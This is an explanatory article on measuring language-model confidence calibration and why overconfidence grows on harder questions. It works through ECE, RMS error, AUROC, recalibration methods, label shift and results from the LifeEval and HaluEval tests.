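# Language model overconfidence on harder questions

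## How confidence, calibration and difficulty are measured

A large language model's answer can come with a confidence, which is a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models and found that they were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

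Suppose a team uses a model's confidence to decide which answers need human review. An expert checks every answer below a review threshold of 90% confidence, and the rest pass unread. Two figures describe how well the threshold works: coverage, the share of all answers that pass without review, and the accepted error rate, the share of passed answers that are wrong. The team chose 90% on easy questions, where the accepted error rate was tolerable, and now gives the model hard ones. Whether the threshold still works depends on whether answers with 90% confidence are still right about nine times in ten, and on whether wrong answers still get lower confidence than right ones. These two properties are measured separately, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

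### Where a confidence score comes from

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia and its confidence might write "Canberra" and then "95%". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, prompts models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Its grading prompt records a missing score as 100%, which can only raise measured confidence.

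How a model is asked for its confidence affects its calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for a probability along with the answer, for a probability in a second round, for several guesses with a probability each, and for a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted to a number. On science-exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error (formula below) was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four.

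Token-level confidence needs no extra question. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, combine the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of a run of tokens with a geometric mean, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

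The run of tokens being scored can be the answer alone or the whole sequence, including the reasoning. If a response has eight reasoning tokens and two answer tokens, and two of the reasoning tokens had probability 0.5 while all the others were close to 1, the answer scores about 1 and the whole sequence scores $0.25^{1/10}$, or 0.87. Ma and colleagues point out that answer tokens can be very likely even after faulty reasoning. Once a model has written a wrong sum, for example, the wrong total follows almost automatically.

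P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model first answers a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" A second prompt repeats the question, gives "George Washington" as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Ma and colleagues divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so if the model assigns 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False", P(True) is 0.9.

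These scores are not interchangeable. A token-level score measures how likely a particular wording is, and the probability of a correct answer may be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The score also depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and recomputed their token scores after different prompts. The scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, and the ranking of the answers also changed. Comparing token-level scores on easy and hard questions is therefore of little use unless both sets were given with the same prompt.

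### Four measures on ten answers

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are correct at each level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as perfect when that share equals the confidence at every level, so that of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 are correct. Few answers have exactly the same confidence score, so researchers usually group answers with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

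Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$ out of $N$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, and needs no bins:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The second term, the share of the model's answers that are correct on this set of questions, is the base rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) works bin by bin. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_b$, then

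$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the version in Humanity's Last Exam, squares the distances before averaging:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight than they have in expected calibration error (ECE). RMS error is never lower than ECE when both are computed on the same bins, so one paper's RMS error is not directly comparable with another's ECE. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes the same relation for the underlying quantities that these binned figures estimate.

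The fourth measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns error ranking: how well confidence places correct answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets you win. With $c^+$ for the confidence of the right answer and $c^-$ for that of the wrong one, and with ties counting half,

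$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here are ten invented answers, six right and four wrong:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +20 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +30 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |

Mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.60, so the overconfidence gap is +0.18. With one bin per confidence level, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22. The RMS error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.01, which is 0.23. AUROC compares each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, giving 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625. Four of these answers would pass the team's 90%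 threshold, and one of the four is wrong, so coverage is 40% and the accepted error rate is 25%.

The ECE is larger than the gap because it ignores the sign of each calibration error, so the two underconfident answers at 40% lower the gap but raise the ECE. An ECE of 0.2 alone doesn't show the direction of the error. A model that is right 70% of the time could have that score with either 90% or 50% confidence, and these are opposite problems when setting a review threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of 100%. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

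Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but this matters less on very hard question sets. Confidence cannot fall below zero, so underconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the model's accuracy. If a model gets 5% of an exam right and its ECE is 0.60, at least 0.55 of that comes from overconfidence.

ECE also depends on how answers are binned. If all ten answers go into a single bin, the ECE shrinks to 0.18, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. Because binning varies, small differences in ECE between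 two studies probably mean nothing.

### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

If the model instead gives each of the same six right answers 99% confidence and each of the four wrong answers 95%, its AUROC is a perfect 1. Its calibration is very poor, because it is 97% confident on average and right 60% of the time. The team's 90% threshold would pass all four wrong answers, although a 97% threshold would catch them all. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe. Real models can show a milder version of this problem. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones well but still had a high ECE.

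If a model gives all ten answers 60% confidence and six are correct, the gap and the ECE are both zero, but the AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, because any threshold accepts either all of them or none. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this constant predictor in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration cannot be the only test. A model can also be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model for its confidence on short factual questions, the RMS error was 0.778 and the AUROC was 0.559.

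The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the mean of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, which is 0.279 for the ten answers in the table. *AugMix* (2019) splits the score into the squared RMS calibration error and the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) across confidence levels. For the table, these parts are 0.054 and 0.225. Adjusting the confidence values can remove the first part. The second shrinks only if the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. They barely separate them here, since 0.225 is only slightly below the 0.24 that a flat 60% confidence on every answer would score.

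The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. It rises with the model's accuracy as well as with how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so it is not comparable to AUROC.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses answers already marked right or wrong to refit the mapping from confidence scores to probabilities, without changing the model itself.

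Platt scaling does this with two numbers. It first turns a confidence $c$ into log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. It then applies a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ and turns the result back into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

A slope below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative intercept lowers every score. A stated confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so anyone fitting stated confidences has to cap them first. Ma and colleagues fitted the slope and intercept to the P(True) scores of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, where the model got 82% right, the slope was 0.53 and the intercept 0.48. On the harder GSM-Hard, where it got 35% right, the slope was 0.57 and the intercept −1.74. A P(True) of 90% therefore becomes 84% on the easier set and 38% on the harder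 one. The slopes are similar, so nearly all of this difference comes from the intercept, which is roughly what a change in the base rate alone would produce.

Platt scaling preserves the ranking of answers by confidence when its slope is positive, so AUROC cannot change. But the fitted slope can be negative, which reverses the ranking. Ma and colleagues report a slope of −0.30 for another small model on an easy set where it got 94% of the answers right. That slope probably means little because there were so few errors to fit.

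Temperature scaling is a simpler method that fits a slope but no intercept. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback across three evaluations. But on a yes-or-no score such as P(True), a slope alone leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't lower a score of 60% to 30%, a correction that hard questions may require.

Isotonic regression replaces the S-shaped formula with the function that has the smallest squared error against the observed right and wrong answers, among all functions that never fall as confidence rises. It can therefore create ties between confidence levels but never reverse their order. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes the usual algorithm, which merges neighbouring groups whenever the less confident group has the higher accuracy. This doesn't happen in the ten-answer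 table, so 95% becomes 75% and both 80% and 40% become 50%. If both of the 40% answers had been right, the method would have pooled them with the 80% group, making four right out of six, and given all six answers 67%.

*Labels in Extremes* (2024) warns that this freedom makes isotonic regression overfit when the sample is small, and recommends Platt's two-parameter method where data are scarce. Ma and colleagues are less concerned about small samples, having seen substantial improvements with as few as 50 examples. Guo and colleagues state that all such methods assume the questions used for fitting and the questions that come later follow the same distribution, an assumption the team with the 90% threshold has violated.

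### What counts as a hard question

Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. Suppose again that a model states 60% confidence on each of ten questions, and that it answers all five easy questions correctly but only one of the five hard ones. Its calibration error on the whole set is still zero, but it is underconfident by 40 points on the easy half and overconfident by 40 points on the hard half. The results for each half depend on how researchers separate easy questions from hard ones, which they do in several ways.

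The oldest way to measure a question's difficulty is to use human labels, such as school grade, expert ratings or the number of steps in a worked solution. These labels have the advantage of existing before any model answers, but they may not reflect what is hard for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human labels with the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and found mostly weak correlations. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH, both of which are sets of mathematics problems.

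A second approach builds difficulty into the task and varies it directly. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, a model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and guesses the age at which they will die. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the best score anyone could achieve on each question, and difficulty is one minus that score. This design isolates difficulty better than the others because nothing else about the task changes. But the difficulty comes entirely from chance, which no knowledge could remove, whereas an obscure fact is hard because the model doesn't know it. A model could be good at recognising one kind of uncertainty and bad at recognising the other.

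Other models' scores offer a third yardstick. Kordi and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing, in its simplest form. Each model $j$ gets an ability $\theta_j$, each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

They fit both sets of numbers together to thousands of models' results. Newer models not included in the fit also lost accuracy steadily as the estimated difficulty rose, which suggests that the scale applies to them too.

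The last option is to define difficulty by the tested model's own accuracy or confidence, which is circular. A model that states 80% confidence on every question and gets a random 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But if the questions it got wrong are labelled "hard", its accuracy on those is zero, so it looks overconfident by 80 points, and on the remaining "easy" questions it looks underconfident by 20 points. This pattern comes entirely from how the questions were sorted. Michael and colleagues regard a related statistical artefact, regression to the mean, as the simplest explanation of the same pattern in people.

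Humanity's Last Exam has this problem to a small degree. Phan and colleagues accepted a short-answer question only if every model in their initial check got it wrong, and they say that low scores are partly by design. The exam therefore tests those models on questions they had already got wrong. Scores for other models are less biased, though some bias remains if those models tend to make the same errors.

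Sorting questions by the model's own confidence has a different problem. It defines hard questions as the ones where confidence is low, so confidence falls on hard questions for any model. A question that the model gets wrong at 99% confidence would also count as easy, and this is the kind of error that the team's threshold lets through.

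## Two ways the gap can widen

A model becomes more overconfident on harder questions whenever its confidence falls by less than its accuracy. Suppose that its mean confidence on a set of questions is a straight-line function of its accuracy on that set:

$$\text{mean confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{accuracy}$$

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the overconfidence gap:

$$\text{gap} = \alpha - (1-\beta) \times \text{accuracy}$$

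If β is below 1, the gap grows as accuracy falls. For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, a model that gets 90% of its answers right has a mean confidence of 85%, which is 5 points too low. When it gets 30% right, its mean confidence is 55%, which is 25 points too high.

At β = 0, confidence does not change with difficulty, as with the earlier model that gives every answer 60% confidence. If that model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, it will look perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, even though it is overconfident by 30 points on the hard ones.

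Psychologists know this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact condition for it. Across a series of tests, the gap and accuracy move in opposite directions if and only if

$$\text{sd(confidence)} \times \text{corr(confidence, accuracy)} < \text{sd(accuracy)}$$

where each test contributes one mean confidence and one accuracy. Dividing both sides by sd(accuracy) turns the left side into the regression slope β, so this is the condition β < 1 again.

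Almost everyone meets the condition for this effect, in which overconfidence grows as scores fall. People who fill in confidences at random meet it because their confidence is uncorrelated with their scores. People whose confidence in each answer exactly equals its chance of being right usually meet it too. Luck changes their scores but not their confidence, so a lucky test looks easy and makes them seem underconfident, while an unlucky one looks hard and makes them seem overconfident. Merkle concludes that the effect is no evidence of how good a judge is. That is too strong for large benchmarks, where luck averages out. At a true accuracy of 70%, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 20-question test but less than 1 point on 2,500 questions. Still, finding the cause of a growing gap requires looking at confidence in right and wrong answers separately.

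### A moved curve with the ranking intact

Let $s$ be any confidence score and $\pi$ the base rate. Let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be how common the score is among right and among wrong answers. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an answer with score $s$ is right, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

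The first term on the right is the log-odds of the base rate. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the score is of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose that questions get harder, but the distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong answers. Then only the first term changes, by the same amount at every score.

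Statisticians call this label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give a medical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so a pandemic changes the share of people who are ill but not the symptoms of the illness. As a result, the probability that someone with a cough is ill also changes.

Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for right answers and on 0 for wrong ones. The log likelihood ratio for a score $s$ is then $1.5s - 1.125$, so a score of 1.25 adds 0.75 to the log odds of being right. On an easy set with a base rate of 90%, the log odds start at 2.20 and rise to about 2.95, which corresponds to a 95% chance of being right. On a hard set with a base rate of 30%, they start at −0.85 and rise to about −0.10, which corresponds to about 48%.

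In terms of odds, the base rate has gone from 9 to 1 in favour to 3 to 7, which is a 21-fold fall, so the odds at every score fall 21-fold as well:

| Share right at a given score, easy set | Share right at the same score, hard set |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82.5% |
| 95% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 4.5% |

AUROC is about 0.86 on both sets. It compares right answers with wrong ones, and the number of each makes no difference.

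The same assumption also produces the straight line at the start of this section. Suppose the model's confidences are the correct ones for the easy set, and it keeps using them on the hard set. Its mean confidence is 92% on right answers and 68% on wrong ones. Label shift leaves those two averages alone, so

$$\text{mean confidence} = 0.68 + 0.24 \times \text{accuracy}$$

At 90% accuracy this gives a mean confidence of 90%, and at 30% accuracy it gives 75%, a gap of 45 points. The slope β is the mean confidence of right answers minus that of wrong ones. It reaches 1 only if the model gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. So under label shift, the gap grows as accuracy falls for any imperfect confidence score.

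Mean confidence fell by 15 points in this example, although the model did not detect that the questions were harder. It fell because wrong answers had lower confidence on both sets, and the hard set has more of them. A drop in mean confidence on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model detects difficulty.

Label shift is easy to correct if one knows the new base rate. Subtracting 3.04 from the log-odds of every confidence, or equivalently dividing the odds by 21, makes the model in the example perfectly calibrated on the hard set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this adjustment for medical scores, because developers often train them on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than clinicians see. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses the same correction, written as the ratio of new to old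 class shares. A Platt or isotonic fit made on the easy set does not adapt to the new base rate by itself, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. It also notes that, for a yes-or-no outcome, shifting the log-odds is equivalent to moving the decision threshold.

Skipping the correction does harm even with the best possible classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated three classes and used such a classifier to list the likely classes for each case, with a rule meant to make the list include the true class with a chosen probability. They then changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 repetitions, lists based on the old shares missed the true class too often, and reweighting the old data to match the new shares fixed this.

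Whether label shift describes language models is an empirical question. An illness causes its symptoms, but being right does not cause a model's confidence as directly, and a harder question can change the scores as well as the answers. There are two alternatives, one worse than label shift and one benign. In the benign case, which statisticians call covariate shift, a given score means the same thing on every set of questions, and hard questions get lower scores. The gap then stays at zero, and an answer with 95% confidence is right 95% of the time on any set.

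### Weaker ranking

On hard questions, the scores of right and wrong answers may move closer together. In the example with normal distributions, let $d$ be the distance between the two centres, $m$ the point halfway between them, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$\ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = d\,(s - m), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

If $d$ shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.64. The log-odds of being right also rise with the score only a third as fast. Confidences that had a Platt slope of 1 on the easy set therefore have a slope of 0.33 on the hard set, and the calibration curve flattens.

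The centres of the scores for right and wrong answers can move closer together in two ways. In the first, the centre for right answers drops from 1.5 to 0.5. At a base rate of 30%, answers with 95% confidence are then right 41% of the time, and mean confidence is 71%. In the second, right answers keep their scores and the centre for wrong answers rises from 0 to 1. AUROC is 0.64 in both cases, but in the second, answers with 95% confidence are right only 30% of the time, the same as the base rate. Mean confidence is 89%, almost what it was on the easy set, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 59 points.

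Weaker ranking widens the gap much only if accuracy also falls. If the base rate stayed at 90%, the model would be underconfident by 12 points in the first case and overconfident by 2 in the second. Accuracy falls on hard questions almost by definition, so the practical question is whether ranking weakens too.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give a reason why it might. A model can commit to a wrong fact early in a response and then continue as fluently as if the fact were right. If a right and a wrong response differ at one key point and are routine everywhere else, scores built from token probabilities can be nearly identical for both. They also prove a limit on how good the ranking can be:

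$$\left|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which is how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. At a base rate of 30%, that uncertainty is 0.61 nats (a unit of information). A score that removes only 0.01 nats of it cannot have an AUROC above 0.65. Srey and colleagues stress that no remapping can recover strong discrimination from a score that carries no information about correctness. In the case where wrong answers gain high scores, recalibration could lower 95% to an accurate 30%, but the team still could not tell which of those answers are right.

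### Telling the two apart

The table lists the predictions. In every row, the confidences were perfectly calibrated on an easy set with 90% accuracy, and the hard set has 30% accuracy. The slope and intercept come from fitting Platt scaling to answers from the hard set.

| What changes on the hard set | Calibration curve | Platt slope | Platt intercept | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the move to the hard set (easy-set values) | On the diagonal | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
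| Base rate only | Lower, equally steep in log-odds; 95% means 47.5% | 1 | −3.04 | 0.86 | +45 points |
| Base rate, and right answers lose high scores | Lower and flatter; 95% means 41% | 0.33 | −1.33 | 0.64 | +41 points |
| Base rate, and wrong answers gain high scores | Lower and flatter; 95% means 30% | 0.33 | −1.83 | 0.64 | +59 points |
| Confidence falls correctly with difficulty | On the diagonal; 95% means 95% | 1 | 0 | Can change | 0 |

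The size of the gap is a poor guide to its cause. The gap is 45 points with the ranking intact and 41 points in one of the cases where the ranking has largely collapsed. The intercept alone is no better, since it ranges from −3.04 to −1.33 across the three overconfident cases even though the base rate falls by the same amount in each. It varies because it gives the log-odds of a correct answer at 50% confidence, and a flatter curve drops less at that point for the same fall in the base rate.

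Real models' confidences are rarely calibrated even on the easy set, so the relevant comparison is between the slopes on easy and hard questions. These slopes were nearly equal in the Llama-3.1-8B fits described earlier.

Slope and AUROC also have to be read together. A model that doubled the log-odds of all its confidences on hard questions would halve the slope but leave AUROC unchanged, because its answers would keep the same ranking. AUROC can also fall while the confidences stay perfectly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its confidences evenly between 0% and 100%, its AUROC is 0.83. If its confidences on hard questions are still calibrated but spread evenly between 0% and 50%, AUROC drops to 0.72, because the answers differ less in their chance of being right.

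Mistaking one case for the other can lead a team to badly misjudge its model's accuracy. Under label shift, the team can estimate accuracy on the hard set without marking any answers. In the example, it would observe a mean confidence of 75%, solve mean confidence = 0.68 + 0.24 × accuracy, and correctly conclude that accuracy is about 30%. Podkopaev and Ramdas rely on more refined estimators of this kind, which need only unlabelled data from the new setting. But if wrong answers have gained high scores, the team observes a mean confidence of 89%, and the same equation gives an accuracy of 84%, although the true figure is still 30%. Marking even a modest sample of hard answers would reveal the error.

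### How much noise explains

Some psychologists have argued that random error in confidence is enough to explain the hard-easy effect. In an invented example, a judge rates 300 answers, 100 each with a true chance of 50%, 70% and 90% of being right. The judge knows these chances but reports them with random error. A quarter of the reports are one step too high and a quarter are one step too low, except that no report can go above 90% or below 50%.

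| True chance of being right | Reported as 50% | Reported as 70% | Reported as 90% | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 0 | 55% |
| 70% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 70% |
| 90% | 0 | 25 | 75 | 85% |
| **Share right** | 55% | 70% | 85% | |

The same 300 answers show both overconfidence and underconfidence. Answers reported at 90% are right 85% of the time (bottom row), which is overconfidence, while answers with a true chance of 90% get an average report of 85% (last column), which is underconfidence. The judge is also 5 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 5 points underconfident on the easiest, even though it has no bias.

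Some research compared people's judgments with known probabilities and found the judgments too cautious, while other research grouped answers by stated confidence and found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to accurate judgments.

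Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, replied that the oldest measure, mean confidence minus accuracy, is the same whichever variable one groups by. In the table it is 70% minus 70%, or zero, either way. If people are overconfident by that measure on a whole set of questions, the grouping cannot be the reason. That answers the claim about overconfidence in general, but noise could still explain the hard-easy effect, which appears in the table even though the overall gap is zero.

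Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to measure how much of the effect is noise in two-choice general-knowledge quizzes. They modelled the errors that arise because reports cannot go beyond the ends of the scale. To remove the luck that Merkle would later analyse, they split each quiz in two and took accuracy from one half and the gap from the other, so that a lucky score could not affect both. In 17 samples from their own laboratory, the slope of the gap against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 after both corrections. In the terms used above, β rose from 0.37 to 0.80, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. They advise caution about the corrected figure because errors in the two corrections may compound.

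Other results suggest a bias in addition to random error. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for separating the two, applied it to a new study, and found clear overconfidence beyond what random error would produce.

Michael and colleagues think noise is part of the explanation for language models. On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Their LifeEval test scores each answer by its actual chance of being right, which rules out luck in the scores but not noise in the stated confidences. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without being aware of it. Averaging several reports would not remove a gap of that kind, because it is not random error around a correct judgment.

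Noise explains why β is below 1 in both cases in the previous section. If the noise is equally strong on easy and hard questions, it may barely change the ranking. If confidence is noisier on hard questions, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more and the ranking weakens. Researchers therefore still need to measure slope and AUROC on hard questions. How they choose questions can also widen the measured gap, through filtering and errors in the answer keys.

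Dorst (2020) argues in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* that such a gap need not be irrational. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin and tosses it 100 times. A rational person would be 60% confident of heads on every toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so that person is certain to be badly miscalibrated. A language model could be miscalibrated in a similar way if a whole set of questions depends on one fact that it has wrong. Its confidence might be reasonable given its training data and still be far too high for every question in the set.

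That defence is little help to someone relying on the answers. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a client whose lawyer puts the chance of winning at 99%, and who then learns that the lawyer's 99% predictions are right only 75% of the time. The client based a decision on the wrong number, whether noise or bias caused the difference. The team with the 90% threshold is in the same position, because it sees only the reported confidences, not the true chances. In the table of 300 answers, those reported at 90% were right 85% of the time. Removing the 100 easiest questions leaves 25 answers reported at 90%, all with a true chance of 70%. The error rate for answers reported at 90% therefore doubles from 15% to 30%, although the judge is as noisy as before.

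## Stated confidence when difficulty is varied

LifeEval, the age-at-death test, gives the most direct measurement of β, the slope of mean confidence against accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked their eleven models 808 questions. A question might ask for the age at which an American man who has reached 25 will die, and for the model's confidence that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. A model might answer 78, with 35% confidence.

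The US life tables behind the scoring give $q_i(s)$, the probability that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Multiplying yearly survival probabilities gives $S_i(a,s)$, the probability that someone already aged $a$ lives to age $i$. A guess $k$ with margin $r$ is then right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

At the hard end, with a margin of 1 year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so the models were about 25 points overconfident. At the easy end, with a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were about 12 points underconfident. Confidence rose 46.3 points between the two margins while the true probability rose 82.4, which makes β about 0.56.

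That average covers very different models. Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. The slope is roughly 1 − β, so it is 0 if confidence falls as much as difficulty rises and 1 if confidence doesn't change. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five models they class as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the six chat models.

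| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Difficulty slope | Answers with strong signs of recalled tables | Slope on answers with no such signs (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% | 0.053 (45) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% | 0.080 (35) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% | 0.177 (692) |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% | 0.412 (36) |
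| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% | 0.238 (261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% | 0.264 (483) |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0% | 0.598 (706) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% | 0.768 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% | 0.875 (238) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% | 0.896 (252) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0% | 0.990 (731) |

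Claude Haiku 3's slope of 0.996 means that its confidence stayed at about 80% whether the margin was 1 year or 20. The spread between models comes mainly from how far they adjusted their confidence, not from how much they knew about lifespans. Their guesses were about equally good, with a mean true probability between 48.4% and 54.5%, against a ceiling of 56.8%.

The last two columns concern memory, since a model that has memorised the public life tables can recall the right confidence. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of recall. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 often seemed to recall specific values, so their low slopes may partly reflect memory, and too few of their answers are free of such signs to tell. The two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no strong signs of recall and still had slopes well below those of most chat models.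 The advantage of reasoning models on this test therefore looks real, but the evidence least affected by recall comes from two models made by one company.

### Difficulty that the question does not reveal

Every LifeEval question includes the margin, so a model can lower its confidence just by reading "within 1 year". Nothing comparable marks an obscure fact or a subtle error in a calculation. LifeEval is therefore a favourable test, and if models adjust their confidence too little on it, they will probably adjust even less when the difficulty isn't stated.

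Another test in the same study, HaluEval, supports this. It gives a model a passage, a question and a ready-made answer, which the prompt presents as the model's own. About half of the answers are deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident on LifeEval, with 49.8% confidence against a true probability of 54.0%. On HaluEval, its confidence averaged 95.7%, but only 52.1% of the answers were correct. This suggests that a model can adjust its confidence well to visible difficulty and still be very poor at detecting errors.

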